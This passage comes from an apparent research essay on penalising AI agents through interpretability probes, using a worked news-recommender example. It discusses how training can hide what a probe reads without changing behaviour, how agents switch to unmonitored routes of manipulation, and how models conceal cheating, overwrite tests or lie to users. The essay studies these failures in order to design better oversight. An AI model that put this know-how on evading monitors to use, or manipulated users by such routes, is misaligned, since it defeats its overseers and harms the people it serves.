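The number α sets the strength and sign of the push. Chen and colleagues' chatbot offered both direct and connecting flights to Hawaii until they pushed its representation of the user towards low social class. It then said there were no direct flights.

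A second set of probes, trained on the last word of the user's message, was two or three percentage points less accurate but better for steering. Steering with these probes succeeded on 93–100% of test questions, compared with 80–93% for the more accurate ones.

Holmov and colleagues found a much larger gap between reading a model's beliefs about the user and steering them. They compressed the activations into a shorter list of numbers, chosen so that writing it into a second copy of the model would reproduce the first copy's beliefs about the user. The uncompressed activations were slightly better for reading. But when the researchers steered Llama-3.1-8B, a direction from the uncompressed activations changed 21% of the model's answers about the user, while one from the compressed version changed 78%. Choi and colleagues likewise found that one middle layer was often enough to read a belief,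 but they could steer reliably only by using all the layers at once.

An intervention needs its own controls, because any strong enough push can disturb a network. In tests by Holmov and colleagues, random pushes of the same size changed 13% of Llama's answers and 27% of Qwen3-8B's. Steering Llama on one user attribute also changed 37% of its answers about the others.

Their experiment on refusals had better controls. They made harmful requests to Llama and pushed its estimate of the user's intentions from hostile towards benign. Refusals fell from 98% to 62%. Random pushes had a much weaker effect, and so did changing the user's apparent gender. This is good evidence that the model uses its estimate of intent. It still refused most of the requests, though, so other factors matter too.

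Newer models also respond differently depending on who they infer the user is. In *user awareness in frontier models*, Zhong, Raghunathan and colleagues found that models including Claude Sonnet 5 can become less suspicious of potentially harmful requests when the user appears to be a well-known AI researcher. This evidence is behavioural, so a designer can't use it to decide where to put a probe.

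### More than one copy

Even if the model uses the variable a probe reads, it may also hold the same information elsewhere. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti tried to remove political leaning from their reconstruction of X's recommender, starting by deleting the left-right direction. Earlier research on word representations had shown that a second direction can encode the same attribute more weakly, so they searched what remained for another direction that correlated with political leaning and deleted that too. They repeated this until they found no statistically significant correlation.

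The altered system recommended accounts that were about half a standard deviation more politically diverse and covered nearly the same topics as before. So the political information had affected the recommendations, and removing it reduced relevance only slightly by this measure. But the procedure removes only what a linear probe can find, and no real user saw the new recommendations.

A penalty on one probe corresponds to the first round of this process. The located and missed parts of a preference, *Z*₁ and *Z*₂ in the causal analysis, could be two copies of the same taste. A designer can look for other copies by removing the probe's direction and training a new probe on the remaining activations, at the same layer and at others. If the new probe can still predict the preference, the first one did not fully capture it.

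Yan, Wu and Le (2026), in *Locating and Controlling Implicit Personalization in Large Language Models*, studied how demographic hints change the films that a chatbot recommends. They used *activation patching*, which copies activations from one run of a model into another, to find the layers that carried the effect. They then suppressed the direction associated with race. In one test on Qwen3-8B, this reduced the share of films that matched racial stereotypes by about 13 percentage points, while suppressing a random direction changed almost nothing.

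That result came at five times the strength needed to delete the direction exactly, which reverses the racial component and makes it four times as large. It therefore shows that the direction can influence recommendations, but not that deleting it would be enough. Yan and colleagues also say their measures cannot distinguish information that is gone from information that is still present but no longer shows in the output, and they did not check whether a new probe could still recover it.

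The suppression was not always selective. In the same conversations on Qwen3-8B, films that matched age stereotypes also fell by about 10 points. In Mistral-7B, by contrast, suppressing the gender direction reduced gender-stereotyped films by 17 points and left racially stereotyped ones almost unchanged. Whether a designer can isolate one variable seems to depend on the model and the variable.

### What a weighted sum misses

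A linear probe only adds up weighted activations, so it can miss information that a network stores in other ways. For instance, two activations might each be either +1 or −1, with matching signs for readers who like partisan politics and opposite signs for readers who don't. No weighted sum of the two can separate the groups, but their product is +1 for the first group and −1 for the second.

The obvious test is to train a more flexible probe on the same activations and see whether it does better. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti tried a small neural network on their smallest chatbot and found no significant improvement for demographics. Preferences may be different. In *Reading Human Preference from Looped Transformer Internal States*, a non-linear readout picked the preferred reply about 65% of the time, four percentage points better than the linear probe. It also used more of the network's activity,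 so non-linearity may not explain the whole gain.

The same paper corrects a mistake about what linear probes can show. An earlier version had concluded that the network represents preference as a comparison between two replies, because a probe that scored each reply separately did badly. But a linear score for the difference between two replies equals the difference between their separate scores:

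*w* · (*h*₁ − *h*₂) = *w* · *h*₁ − *w* · *h*₂

A linear probe therefore cannot show whether the network stores a comparison between replies or a score for each one. This matters to a designer because protecting one is a different task from protecting the other.

A flexible probe can work out an answer the network never computed. If the activations preserve most of the words in a conversation, a powerful enough probe could infer the user's politics from those words. A *control task* checks for this by giving each type of input an arbitrary label and training the same kind of probe to predict the labels. If the probe does nearly as well on those labels as on real preferences, its accuracy is weak evidence that the network computed the preferences.

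Some newer readouts are non-linear and don't need a list of attributes. One example, from the Transformer Circuits Thread, an online series by Anthropic's interpretability team, uses one language model trained to describe activations in words and another trained to rebuild the activations from the description. The descriptions include user traits such as gender and occupation. They could help a designer notice a variable nobody had thought to probe for, but the training does not directly reward faithfulness.

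### Moods and other stand-ins

People who get what they want are often in a good mood and more likely to press the thumbs-up button. A probe trained on data from these users may learn to detect mood or approval instead of preference. It could still pass an ordinary test, because the test users show the same correlation. An agent trained against the probe could then change a user's tastes without penalty, as long as it kept the user equally cheerful. A better test varies users' tastes and moods independently.

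Attributes can also merge inside the network. Holmov and colleagues found that benign intent, trust in AI, tolerance of AI errors and a friendly manner lay along almost the same direction. If a designer used that direction to stop a chatbot from inflating users' trust, the probe's reading might rise simply because a user had become friendlier.

Steering can reveal that a probe has found only a correlate of its target, if the effect is the opposite of what was expected. Cheng and colleagues expected a chatbot to flatter less if they steered it towards assuming the user wanted objectivity. Instead it hedged more, and they count hedging as a form of sycophancy. They suggest that a less "objective" model may be more opinionated and so more direct. More generally, they warn that their directions may capture features of language that accompany an assumption rather than the assumption itself.

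They also added sentences to 300 prompts telling the model to assume, or not to assume, that the user was seeking something such as emotional support. Nearly all the probes responded in the expected direction. But a probe that only detected the words "emotional support" in a positive statement could also pass this test, so the result is weaker evidence than it looks. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti made that kind of shortcut harder by including other people in their training conversations, such as a poor user who mentions a rich neighbour.

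A probe meant to find what the user wants could also find the model's own preferences by mistake, especially if the model usually favours what users favour. *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models* (2026) describes a direction that governs which of two tasks a model chooses. Pushing one task up and the other down along this direction moved the chance of choosing the first from about 5% to about 95%, on average across six personas. Testing whether a probe has found the user's preferences or the model's requires users who want things the model would normally avoid.

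*UPSHIFT* (2026) offers useful tests for individual preferences. It derives a direction for each user from feedback in past sessions and adds it to the model's activations when the user asks something new. The tests compare each user's direction with its reverse and with another user's direction, including on topics the past sessions didn't cover. If users liked responses produced with another user's direction as much as those produced with their own, the directions would probably represent something most people like, such as clear writing.

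### The user's preference and the model's estimate

A probe could pass all these tests and still measure only the model's estimate of the user. Cheng and colleagues asked people what reply they would expect to messages that implicitly sought validation. When the message was addressed to a person, 94% of the answers were emotional support or reassurance. When it was addressed to an AI system, 58% were, and the rest were information. Language models still gave such messages high scores for validation-seeking, so a probe that reproduced those scores perfectly would be measuring a mistaken view of many users.

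The designer has to choose whether to train the probe on the model's beliefs about the user's preferences or on the preferences users report. A probe trained on the model's beliefs is more likely to find the variable that drives the agent's choices, which the designer needs to find to remove an incentive. But if the user's preferences change and the model's estimate doesn't, the penalty will miss the change. Training on users' reports addresses that problem, but may produce a probe for something the agent does not use. Comparing the probe's readings with users' reports and with the model's later behaviour would show how far the two targets differ.

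The probe penalty also needs *p*₁, the agent's prediction of what the user's preference will be after its action, whereas the probes in these studies read what a model has inferred about a user so far. A recommender may have learned that angry posts bring more clicks over a month without ever computing how those posts affect the reader. The probe would then have no prediction to read, but the recommender could still change her preferences. To check whether a model makes such a prediction, a designer could record activations just before each action and test whether they predict the reader's later change in taste better than her history and the chosen post do.

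The causal method also needs the preferences the reader would have had under the default action, which are even harder to obtain. Those preferences never came about, so nobody can label an activation with them. The designer could run the agent's world model as though the app had taken the default action, then apply the probe, but would be relying on the model's prediction and the probe in a situation new to both. The designer could check the result for each reader in a simulator, but only on average in a randomised trial with real readers.

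In the three models that Holmov and colleagues studied, the representations of different users were all very similar, clustering around a default user who was male, European, middle-income and apolitical. If a world model uses a default like this when it lacks evidence, it could set the baseline *p*₀ for a committed partisan to apolitical. The penalty would then reward the app for making her less political, when the app was supposed to leave her politics alone.

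## When a penalty on one variable shifts influence to another

Suppose the news app's designer has a probe that accurately measures a reader's taste for partisan politics. The app can also get clicks by making her anxious about missing something, which the probe doesn't measure. The causal analysis shows that an incentive to make her anxious may remain. It doesn't show whether penalising the app for influencing her political taste leads it to make her more anxious. That depends on how much each kind of influence adds to the app's reward and how much it subtracts.

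### Two routes to the same clicks

Let *e*₁ be the effort the app puts into changing the reader's taste, and *e*₂ the effort it puts into making her anxious. Neither can be negative, and the probe reads only *e*₁. In this invented example, training pushes the app towards the highest value of

4(*e*₁ + *e*₂) − (*e*₁ + *e*₂)²/2 − 0.5*e*₂ − *k**e*₁

The first term is the reward from influencing her, and the second makes each extra unit of influence worth less than the last. Making her anxious subtracts an extra 0.5 per unit, perhaps because few posts do it well. The last term is the probe penalty, with weight *k*.

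Each unit of influence therefore subtracts *k* from the app's score if it goes through her taste and 0.5 if it goes through her anxiety. The two routes are otherwise equivalent, so the app uses the one with the smaller deduction. If that deduction is *c* per unit, the app chooses 4 − *c* units, for a net score of (4 − *c*)²/2.

| Penalty *k* | *e*₁, which the probe reads | *e*₂ | Total influence | Value to the app |
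|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4 | 0 | 4 | 8 |
| 0.4 | 3.6 | 0 | 3.6 | 6.48 |
| 1 | 0 | 3.5 | 3.5 | 6.125 |
| 10 | 0 | 3.5 | 3.5 | 6.125 |

A penalty below 0.5 only makes the app push a little less on her taste. Above 0.5, the app pushes on her anxiety instead and the probe's reading drops to zero. Raising the penalty further changes nothing. A designer who watched only the probe would think the manipulation had stopped, although seven-eighths of it remained.

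The app could instead give up manipulation and recommend articles she already wants to read. If being honest in this way is worth 7 and there is no penalty, the app still manipulates her, because manipulation is worth 8. A penalty of about 0.26 is enough to make honesty the better choice, and the app never turns to her anxiety, because that is worth only 6.125.

If honesty is worth 5, the app switches to the other route whatever the value of *k*. To prevent this, the designer would have to penalise both routes. With a penalty of 1 on each, the app can get at most 4.5 from manipulation, which is less than the 5 it gets from honesty.

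### How well one route replaces the other

Changing the reader's taste and making her anxious are perfect substitutes in this example, because the reward depends only on their sum. Real forms of influence may substitute for each other less well, or even reinforce each other. *Power and Limitations of Aggregation in Compound AI Systems* (2026) gives the economists' version of this distinction, in which two tasks are substitutes if effort on one makes further effort on the other harder, and complements if it makes that further effort easier.

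Replacing the squared term in the example with (*e*₁² + *e*₂²)/2 + *s**e*₁*e*₂ covers these cases. Setting *s* to 1 gives the original example. A penalty of 6 reduces *e*₁ to zero in every row below.

| *s* | Relation between the routes | *e*₁ and *e*₂ without a penalty | *e*₁ and *e*₂ with a penalty of 6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Perfect substitutes | 4 and 0 | 0 and 3.5 |
| 0.5 | Partial substitutes | 3 and 2 | 0 and 3.5 |
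| 0 | Independent | 4 and 3.5 | 0 and 3.5 |
| −0.5 | Complements | 7.67 and 7.33 | 0 and 3.5 |

With the penalty, the effort on her anxiety is 3.5 in every row, but the penalty increased it only in the first two. In the third, the app was already making her just as anxious without the penalty. In the last, the penalty cut that effort by more than half, which might happen if partisan readers are the easiest to alarm. So a designer who finds anxious readers after training can't tell whether the penalty caused their anxiety without comparing them with readers of an app trained without the penalty.

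Neural networks can switch from one cue to a substitute without any sign of trying to avoid detection. In *A Whac-A-Mole Dilemma*, Li, Evtimov and colleagues (2022) trained image classifiers to tell urban cars from country cars. The background matched the type of car in 95% of the training pictures, and so did an object beside the car, such as a fireplug or a cow. Several methods that reduced the classifiers' reliance on one of these cues increased their reliance on the other.

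### How much the probe covers

A probe may pick up some of the influence it was not built to detect. Suppose it registers a fifth of the app's effort on the reader's anxiety, so that each unit of that effort lowers the app's score by 0.5 + 0.2*k*. The app still switches once *k* passes 0.625, but raising the penalty further now keeps reducing the influence. Once *k* passes about 1.7, an honest strategy worth 5 becomes the better choice.

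But honest recommendations can also change a reader's preferences. If an honest recommendation moves the probe's reading by 0.5, it is worth 5 − 0.5*k* to the app, and no value of *k* makes it the app's best choice.

Hochberg (2026), in *Fixed or just hidden?*, reaches a similar result in a model of an agent that can work honestly, cheat openly or cheat in a concealed way. A monitor catches open cheating with probability *d*ₒ and concealed cheating with a lower probability *d*ₖ. An agent that gets caught loses its reward of 1, and concealment costs it *c*. Concealment beats open cheating when

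*d*ₒ − *d*ₖ > *c*

A fine on top of the lost reward increases the advantage of concealing cheating. The fine can still eliminate concealed cheating, but only if the monitor flags it more often than honest work. In one illustrative case, the fine must exceed 8.7 times the reward. The developer can't calculate the fine needed from the monitor's flags alone, because they don't show how much cheating the monitor misses.

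Coverage may also shrink as agents gain new abilities. Wang and Huang (2026), in *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation*, adapt Holmström and Milgrom's 1991 economic model, in which workers neglect tasks their employer can't measure. They assume that each of an AI agent's tools, and many pairs of tools, add something new to evaluate. If every pair does, ten tools create at least 55 things to check and twenty create at least 210. A developer whose checks grow only in proportion to the number of tools will cover a smaller share of these things as tools are added.

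Their theorem is about neglecting good qualities rather than manipulating people, and we can't tell from the number of unmonitored routes of influence how much reward any of them would bring. Still, a news app that can also send notifications and chat with its readers has more ways to influence them than one that only orders a feed.

*Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (2018) uses the same economics to argue that it can be better to weaken the incentive on a measurable task, to avoid distorting the tasks nobody can measure. The worked example gives a reason to consider this, because a penalty of 0.4 leaves slightly more influence than a penalty of 1, but the probe can detect all of it.

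### What honesty pays

A designer can also reduce manipulation by rewarding honesty more. In the worked example, if the honest strategy were worth more than 6.125, it would be the better choice even with a probe that detected none of the reader's anxiety.

Experiments on coding support this. In *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL*, Wong, Engels and Nanda (2026) trained a language model on programming problems that it could appear to solve by overwriting the tests. They estimated that with a monitor that was 90% accurate and erred at random, cheating would earn an average reward of 0.8 and an honest attempt about 1.25. Cheating was much less common with this monitor than without one. Without a monitor, the model learned to cheat in every run on the hard problems, but in only 60% of runs when easier problems were mixed in.

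The value of honesty can also vary from task to task. In Hochberg's model, a penalty restores honest work on tasks the agent is confident it can solve, but may lead it to conceal its cheating on others. In one example, the agent switches to concealment once it puts the chance that a task is impossible above 8%. By analogy, the news app might become honest with readers it can easily please but keep manipulating those for whom it has no good articles, and an average over all readers could hide this difference.

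Hochberg also considers rewarding the agent for reporting that it can't solve a task, and checking a sample of these reports to discourage false ones. A recommender could similarly earn a reward for showing nothing when it has nothing suitable, if someone could check that this was true.

Another option in the model is to remove the reward for all cheating, detected or not, so that the agent gains nothing by concealing it. This is closer to cutting the causal path than to penalising a reading. But developers can only remove rewards they know about, and they often rely on their monitors to find them.

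### Goodhart's law

In 1975 the economist Charles Goodhart observed that a statistical pattern "will tend to collapse" once someone uses it for control, an observation now known as Goodhart's law. His first-person account, reposted as *Goodhart's law* (2018), explains what prompted it. Central banks were trying to control inflation by setting targets for the money supply, and each tended to choose the measure of money with the most stable relationship to national income. By 1975 many of these relationships had broken down, and the breakdown seemed worst for the measures the banks had chosen.

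McIntyre (2000) attributes Goodhart's law to the ease with which financial institutions can invent new types of asset. This is substitution, like the app's switch from taste to anxiety. A designer who picks the most accurate of several probes is in a similar position to the central banks, because she measured its accuracy before training against it. The comparison is only a warning, though, because Goodhart called his law a humorous, throwaway line based on limited observation, and he acknowledged that the oil shock and other disturbances of 1973–74 might have weakened the relationships anyway.

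*Embedded Agency* (2019) lists four mechanisms behind Goodhart's law. In one of them, *extremal Goodhart*, optimisation pushes a system outside the range in which the measure was correlated with the goal. The worked example fits this well. While the penalty is below 0.5, the probe's reading equals the total influence, so a designer who tried only small penalties would think the probe was perfect.

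El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, distinguish a weak form of the law, in which over-optimising the measure doesn't help the goal, from a strong form, in which it harms the goal. They prove that which form occurs depends on the probability of very large gaps between the measure and the goal. In the worked example, raising the penalty from 1 to 10 achieves nothing, which resembles the weak form. But if a unit of anxiety harms the reader twice as much as a unit of changed taste, introducing the penalty raises the total harm from 4 to 7.

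### The nearest unblocked strategy

Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on AI safety, described how an AI might change its plan just enough to escape each new penalty its programmers add. In Arbital's *Nearest unblocked strategy*, an AI whose goal is human happiness plans to give people heroin. The programmers penalise that, so it turns to cocaine. They penalise a list of drugs, and it starts to design a new one. After they forbid it to drug people itself, it plans to pay humans to do so, and later to run an advertising campaign for heroin.

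Yudkowsky expects this problem under three conditions:

- The AI searches for whatever serves its goal, so a similar option can replace a blocked one.
- The possibilities are too many and too complicated for anyone to be sure of having ruled out all the similar options. In noughts and crosses, a designer could check every square.
- The designers can't define exactly what they value. A chess program has an exact definition of winning, but nobody has one for treating a user well.

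A recommender trained for engagement plausibly meets all three, although how widely it searches depends on its training.

In a comment, Paul Christiano largely agreed but drew a different conclusion. He thought it unlikely that anyone would build a system that maximised something and used an ad hoc penalty to rule out bad solutions, because the design looked "totally doomed". Yudkowsky suspected that agents trained on human approval would have the same problem. A recommender trained on clicks with a probe penalty is close to the design Christiano described.

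Yudkowsky also compared the pattern to people who obey the letter of a law but evade its spirit. *Large Language Models Hack Rewards, and Society* (2026) reports similar behavior in language models, which learned to exploit gaps in regulations because doing so earned them reward, without being told to.

One possible answer is to teach an AI the general rule behind the penalties. *Nearest unblocked strategy versus learning patches* raises the question of whether an AI could infer the restrictions people want from enough examples, without learning to manipulate the human instead. A designer who replaced the probe for partisan taste with one for manipulation in general would face the same question.

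### Where influence on a user could go

There is little evidence about where an agent would turn if designers protected its user's preferences. These are some possibilities for the news app:

- It could change the reader's beliefs, for example by presenting old stories as breaking news. This has the most support, because the chatbots that Williams and colleagues trained learned to lie about failed bookings. They had no probe to avoid, however, so their lies show that the route can pay, not that a penalty would lead an agent to it.
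- It could change the options it shows her, leaving out calmer stories so that she clicks on partisan ones without liking them any more than before. The chatbot that Chen and colleagues steered did hide direct flights from a user, but the researchers had altered its activations, and it was not seeking reward. That an app would learn to do this under a penalty is conjecture.
- It could choose its timing, sending notifications when she is tired. This is conjecture.
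- It could change her emotional state, making her angry or anxious. This is also conjecture as a response to a probe penalty, although Carey and colleagues' warning about proxies applies to it.
- It could work through other people, for example by showing partisan stories to friends who will pass them on. The only support for this is Yudkowsky's thought experiment, in which the AI pays humans to give people drugs.

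Showing political stories to a reader's friends might still change her own taste for partisan politics. If the app's world model predicts that her friends will persuade her, an accurate probe should register the change. The probe would miss it if the app had learned only that showing her friends these stories leads to more clicks from her.

### Whether training finds the other route

All of this assumes that the agent finds its best strategy. Real training adjusts a network step by step from what it already does, and some researchers expect it to settle on whichever strategy is easiest to learn. If a new form of manipulation is harder to learn than honesty, a penalty on the old form may be enough to make the agent honest.

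In the worked example, honesty is worth 5 and the penalty on changing the reader's taste is 1. The app then switches to making her anxious only if the effort is less than about 0.84 per unit. At the original effort of 0.5 per unit, a one-off effort of more than 1.125 to learn the new route would also make honesty the better choice. Nobody seems to have measured how much effort it takes to influence real users or to learn a new way of doing so.

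A strategy that is rare at first may also take a long time to spread. In Hochberg's basic model, rarity only delays the outcome. Concealed cheating takes twice as long to overtake open cheating if it starts out one ten-thousandth as common instead of one hundredth. In simulations with a more realistic learning method, however, very rare concealed cheating sometimes failed to spread before training ended.

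Honesty can be hard to learn too. When Hochberg simulated a single network that handled every kind of task, honest reports often failed to replace concealed cheating, even though they earned more reward. Rewarding reports from the start of training nearly always solved this. In another experiment by Wong and colleagues, a medical chatbot earned 1 point for a correct answer and half a point for agreeing with a patient who was wrong. It learned to agree with patients, which is manipulation of a kind, because this was easier to learn than the strategy that earned more points.

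Some experiments suggest that agents often don't shift their influence to another variable when one is penalized. In *Proactive Monitoring and Mitigation of Reward Hacking in Recursively Improving AI* (2026), subtracting a probe penalty from the reward kept cheating near zero in all three training runs, and honest performance improved.

Hochberg also reanalysed 266 published runs in which coding models earned reward for passing a visible test and incurred a penalty from a deception probe. A model that passes the visible test but fails hidden ones may be cheating. The pass rates on the visible test and on all the tests differed by more than 30 percentage points in 13 of the 90 runs with the strongest penalty and in 21 of 29 additional runs with no penalty.

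Low probe scores were much less reassuring. In 67 of the 266 runs, the model's answers received low probe scores both when processed by the trained model and when processed by a copy of the original. In 33 of those 67 runs, the pass rates still differed by more than 10 percentage points.

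## How the training signal acts on internal representations

When training lowers a probe's reading, the news app may have changed what it does to its readers, or only how it represents them. Which is more likely depends partly on how the designer uses the reading. She can add it to a *loss*, a number that training reduces by calculating how each of the network's weights affects it, or she can subtract it from the reward and let reinforcement learning favour the outputs with the highest reward. Both methods penalise a high reading, but only the loss makes training calculate how to change the activations to lower it.

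### A reading in the loss

Let θ stand for all the network's weights, *h* for the activations they produce and *L* for the ordinary loss on the task. With the probe's reading *p* added, training minimises

*L*(θ) + λ*p*(*h*)

It does this by computing the *gradient*, the rate at which the total changes with each weight, and then moving every weight a little in the direction that lowers the total. By the chain rule, the penalty's part of the gradient is

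λ · (∂*p*/∂*h*) · (∂*h*/∂θ)

For a linear probe without σ, ∂*p*/∂*h* is *w*, the probe's weight vector. The gradient therefore gives the exact direction the probe measures, and the penalty pushes the activations the opposite way.

Suppose two activations both encode a reader's taste for partisan politics, and each starts at 1. The rest of the network adds them together to decide how partisan her feed should be, and a total of 2 gets the most clicks. The probe reads only *h*₁. Training then minimises

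(*h*₁ + *h*₂ − 2)²/2 + |*h*₁|

If each update moves the activations by a tenth of the gradient, they change as follows.

| | *h*₁, which the probe reads | *h*₂ | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| After one update | 0.9 | 1 | 1.9 |
| After two updates | 0.81 | 1.01 | 1.82 |
| Lowest possible loss | 0 | 2 | 2 |

The penalty lowers *h*₁, which makes the feed slightly less partisan, and the task loss then raises *h*₂ to compensate. By the end, the probe reads zero and the feed is exactly as partisan as before. Real training changes weights rather than activations, but the weight changes can produce the same shift.

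Training can halve the activation that the probe reads and double the weight that the next layer gives it. This halves the probe's reading and leaves the network's output unchanged, without requiring a second copy of the activation.

None of this proves that training will hide the taste instead of changing the feed. If a less partisan feed got nearly as many clicks, the penalty might change both. *The Future of Aligning Deep Learning systems*, a 2026 forum post, gives a reason to expect hiding. It argues that a behaviour such as cheating probably depends on circuits all over a network, whereas a probe reads a single direction, and gradient descent can rotate one direction much faster than it can rebuild many circuits. This argument is about which change is easier to learn, and that could differ between behaviours. *Obfuscated Activations Bypass LLM Latent-Space Defenses* (Bailey, Serrano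 and colleagues, 2026) showed that hiding is at least possible, because language models can behave harmfully while monitors of their internals give normal readings.

### A reading in the reward

If *y* is the output that the network samples, such as a post to show, reinforcement learning with a probe penalty tries to maximise the expected value of

*R*(*y*) − λ*p*(*y*, θ)

The weights affect this quantity in two ways. They determine how likely the network is to choose each output, and they determine the activations that the probe reads once it has chosen. Schulman, Heess and colleagues (2015), in *Gradient Estimation Using Stochastic Computation Graphs*, derived the gradient for cases like this, in which the same weights appear both in the probabilities and in the quantity being averaged. Here it is the expected value of

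[*R*(*y*) − λ*p*(*y*, θ)] · ∂log π(*y*)/∂θ − λ · ∂*p*(*y*, θ)/∂θ

where π(*y*) is the probability of choosing *y*. Everything before the minus sign that follows ∂θ is the *output term*, which makes well-rewarded outputs likelier. The rest is the *activation term*, which lowers the reading for a given output by changing the activations. It is the same push that does the damage when the reading is in the loss.

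An ordinary policy-gradient method computes the output term and drops the activation term, because it treats the reward as an external number and never differentiates the probe. As Schulman and colleagues point out, the output term needs only sampled reward values, so it can be estimated even when the reward has no derivative.

Say the app is equally likely to show an angry post, which brings 3 clicks and a probe reading of 0.8, or a calm one, which brings 2 clicks and a reading of 0.2. If λ is 5, the reward is −1 for the angry post and 1 for the calm post. The update makes the calm post more likely, but it doesn't calculate how the network could have shown the angry post with a lower reading. The update would have the same form if the designer replaced the probe with a team of researchers who studied the activations for a week and wrote down a score.

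The output term can still favour outputs that the probe misclassifies. *The Future of Aligning Deep Learning systems* argues that this should be rare at first. Suppose the probe flags 16 of the first 32 outputs. If the probe starts out accurate, nearly all of the other 16 are harmless, so the reward mostly reinforces harmless behaviour.

Some invented numbers show how long that reassurance might last. If half of the app's outputs are manipulative and the probe catches 95% of those with no false alarms, about one in 21 unflagged outputs is manipulative. But if the undetected manipulation gets more clicks than honesty, and each round of training raises its odds relative to honesty by 10%, manipulative and honest outputs become equally common among the unflagged ones after about 31 rounds.

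Researchers disagree about how much harder a probe is to break when its score is used only in the reward, with no gradients passing through the probe. In *It Is Reasonable To Research How To Use Model Internals In Training* (2026), Neel Nanda, who leads an interpretability team at Google DeepMind, says he is less worried about this use than about training with gradients through the probe, but he doesn't know how much harder it makes the probe to break. One commenter there guessed that a model would still learn quite quickly not to trigger the probe. The commenter thought the result might even be worse, because a way of evading the probe found by trial and error might also defeat other probes, while differentiating through a probe mostly defeats just that one.

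### Readings that the choice cannot affect

Dropping the term also makes it matter where the designer puts her probe. Suppose the probe reads the app's estimate of the reader's taste just before the app chooses a post. The reading is then the same whichever post the app chooses. Subtracting the same number from every option's reward favours none of them, and Schulman and colleagues prove that a quantity the choice doesn't influence contributes nothing to the output term on average. The penalty would therefore have no effect on that choice, however large λ was.

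Putting the same penalty in a loss would lower the probe's reading, because the activation term would directly change the app's estimate of her taste. This is hardly an improvement, since the app would learn to represent her taste differently but have no reason to change how it treats her.

A penalty in the reward therefore has to use activations that depend on which post the app chooses, such as its prediction of her taste after each possible post (*p*₁ in the original proposal). This restriction is weaker over a longer period, because tonight's posts can affect the estimate that the probe reads tomorrow.

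### Reading a frozen copy

The representations still change when the activation term is dropped, because the weights that choose the post also produce the activations. An update that makes calm posts more likely can therefore change the probe's reading on angry ones. The output term doesn't push this change toward a lower reading. But if the reading on some manipulative posts happens to fall, those posts receive more reward, and the next updates make them more likely.

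A designer can avoid this by reading a *frozen model copy*, a copy of the starting model that she doesn't train. The trained model writes the output, the copy processes it, and the probe reads the copy's activations. If θ₀ stands for the copy's weights, the reading is *p*(*y*, θ₀). Since θ does not appear in it,

∂*p*(*y*, θ₀)/∂θ = 0

When a frozen copy of the model scores the outputs, the activation term is exactly zero, so the policy-gradient method leaves nothing out. Prasad and colleagues used this setup and found that their reward probes worked about as well on the trained model's own activations after training, so any drift in that case did little harm.

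With a frozen copy, the trained model can lower the reading only by changing its output. That rules out the shift from *h*₁ to *h*₂, but not an output whose effect the copy predicts wrongly. The copy also lacks anything the model learns during training. If the app learns that a certain kind of headline makes people more partisan, the copy may still predict no change in the reader's taste, and the probe will have nothing to penalise. The copy also can't show why the trained model chose the headline, except to the extent that the reason can be inferred from the headline and the reader's history.

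Training against a probe is similar to what developers have done for years with reward models, the networks that many of them train to score a chatbot's replies. A commenter on Nanda's post observed that a reward model is often a language model with a linear readout on its last layer, which makes it more or less a probe.

### World models that only predict

So far one set of weights has done everything. Some agents instead have a separate world model, with weights φ, that predicts what readers will do, and a planner, with weights θ, that uses the predictions to choose posts. If the designer trains φ only to reduce prediction error, the probe penalty never enters its loss:

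- the world model minimises its prediction error, which depends on φ;
- the planner maximises *R* − λ*p*, by changing θ alone.

The penalty then does not train the world model to obscure what it represents about the reader. If a separate activation for her taste helps the model predict her clicks, the penalty does not move that information elsewhere.

This stays true even if the designer trains the planner by differentiating through the world model and the probe. The gradient passes through φ to reach θ, but as long as she holds φ fixed during that step, the update changes only the choice of posts. The gradient does make it more efficient to search for posts on which the probe is wrong. With or without gradients, the planner can still influence the reader in ways the probe doesn't cover, such as by making the reader anxious.

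Training the two parts together removes the protection. The network still needs information about the reader's taste to predict clicks, but the prediction error does not determine where the network stores it. A penalty in the loss pushes that information away from the direction the probe reads. The easiest way to reduce both the prediction error and the penalty is to store the information elsewhere, as in the move from (1, 1) to (0, 2). If the penalty is only in the reward, its effect is less direct. The output term strengthens activations that lead to well-rewarded posts. Because the penalty lowers the reward for posts that trigger the probe, the strengthened activations may increasingly be ones the probe doesn't read.

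Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, has made the best-known case for keeping the parts separate. In *In (highly contingent!) defense of interpretability-in-the-loop ML training*, Byrnes (2026) uses the example of compassion. A person can feel bad merely from believing that a distant friend is suffering, so he concludes that the brain's reward system must respond to particular activity inside a learned world model. In effect, the brain trains on a probe of its own beliefs, yet people can generally still tell that their friends are suffering.

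Byrnes's explanation is that the brain stores beliefs and desires in different places and updates them differently. In his simplified picture, prediction errors train the beliefs, and desires are learned scores of how good or bad a thought or plan is. The probe reads the beliefs and changes the reward, which changes the desires but doesn't directly change the beliefs, so there is no gradient that would make the probe less accurate. He does not extend this explanation to today's language models, which lack the separation.

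A few days later, on 13 February 2026, Byrnes added a footnote saying that this was oversimplified. Suppose a probe for deception feeds into the reward, and the agent's beliefs already include two deceptive plans, one that the probe detects and one that it doesn't. Learning to predict will not create the undetected plan or push the agent towards it, but if the agent happens to try it, the reward will make the agent repeat it. Worse, a plan that partly evades the probe may earn part of the reward, and the agent can then improve it step by step. Both are further effects of the output term. Byrnes still thinks the design is much less obviously doomed than training a language model directly against a probe, because the reward can't rewrite the agent's beliefs.

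He also doubts that the human version is very robust. People can learn to direct their attention so as to avoid an unpleasant innate reaction, for instance by not making eye contact, while still understanding what the other person feels. Similarly, the news app's planner could avoid the inputs that make the world model represent a reader's taste in the usual way. The designer could partly rule this out by running the probe on a standard set of questions about each reader, as well as on the planner's own choices.

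It is not clear how to build the separation into a network that lacks it. One commenter on Byrnes's post suggested *gradient routing*, which restricts each kind of update to chosen weights, so that rewards from the probe would change only the weights responsible for desires. The commenter added that such weights may not exist, and that creating them might reduce the network's performance.

### Hiding race from a classifier

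An experiment from 2018 tested what happens when the activation term is present and the probe keeps learning. Elazar and Goldberg (2018), in *Adversarial Removal of Demographic Attributes from Text Data*, wanted a network to classify tweets without encoding who had written them. They trained three parts:

- an encoder, which turned each tweet into a list of numbers;
- a classifier, which used those numbers for a main task, such as telling whether the tweet had originally contained a happy or a sad emoji;
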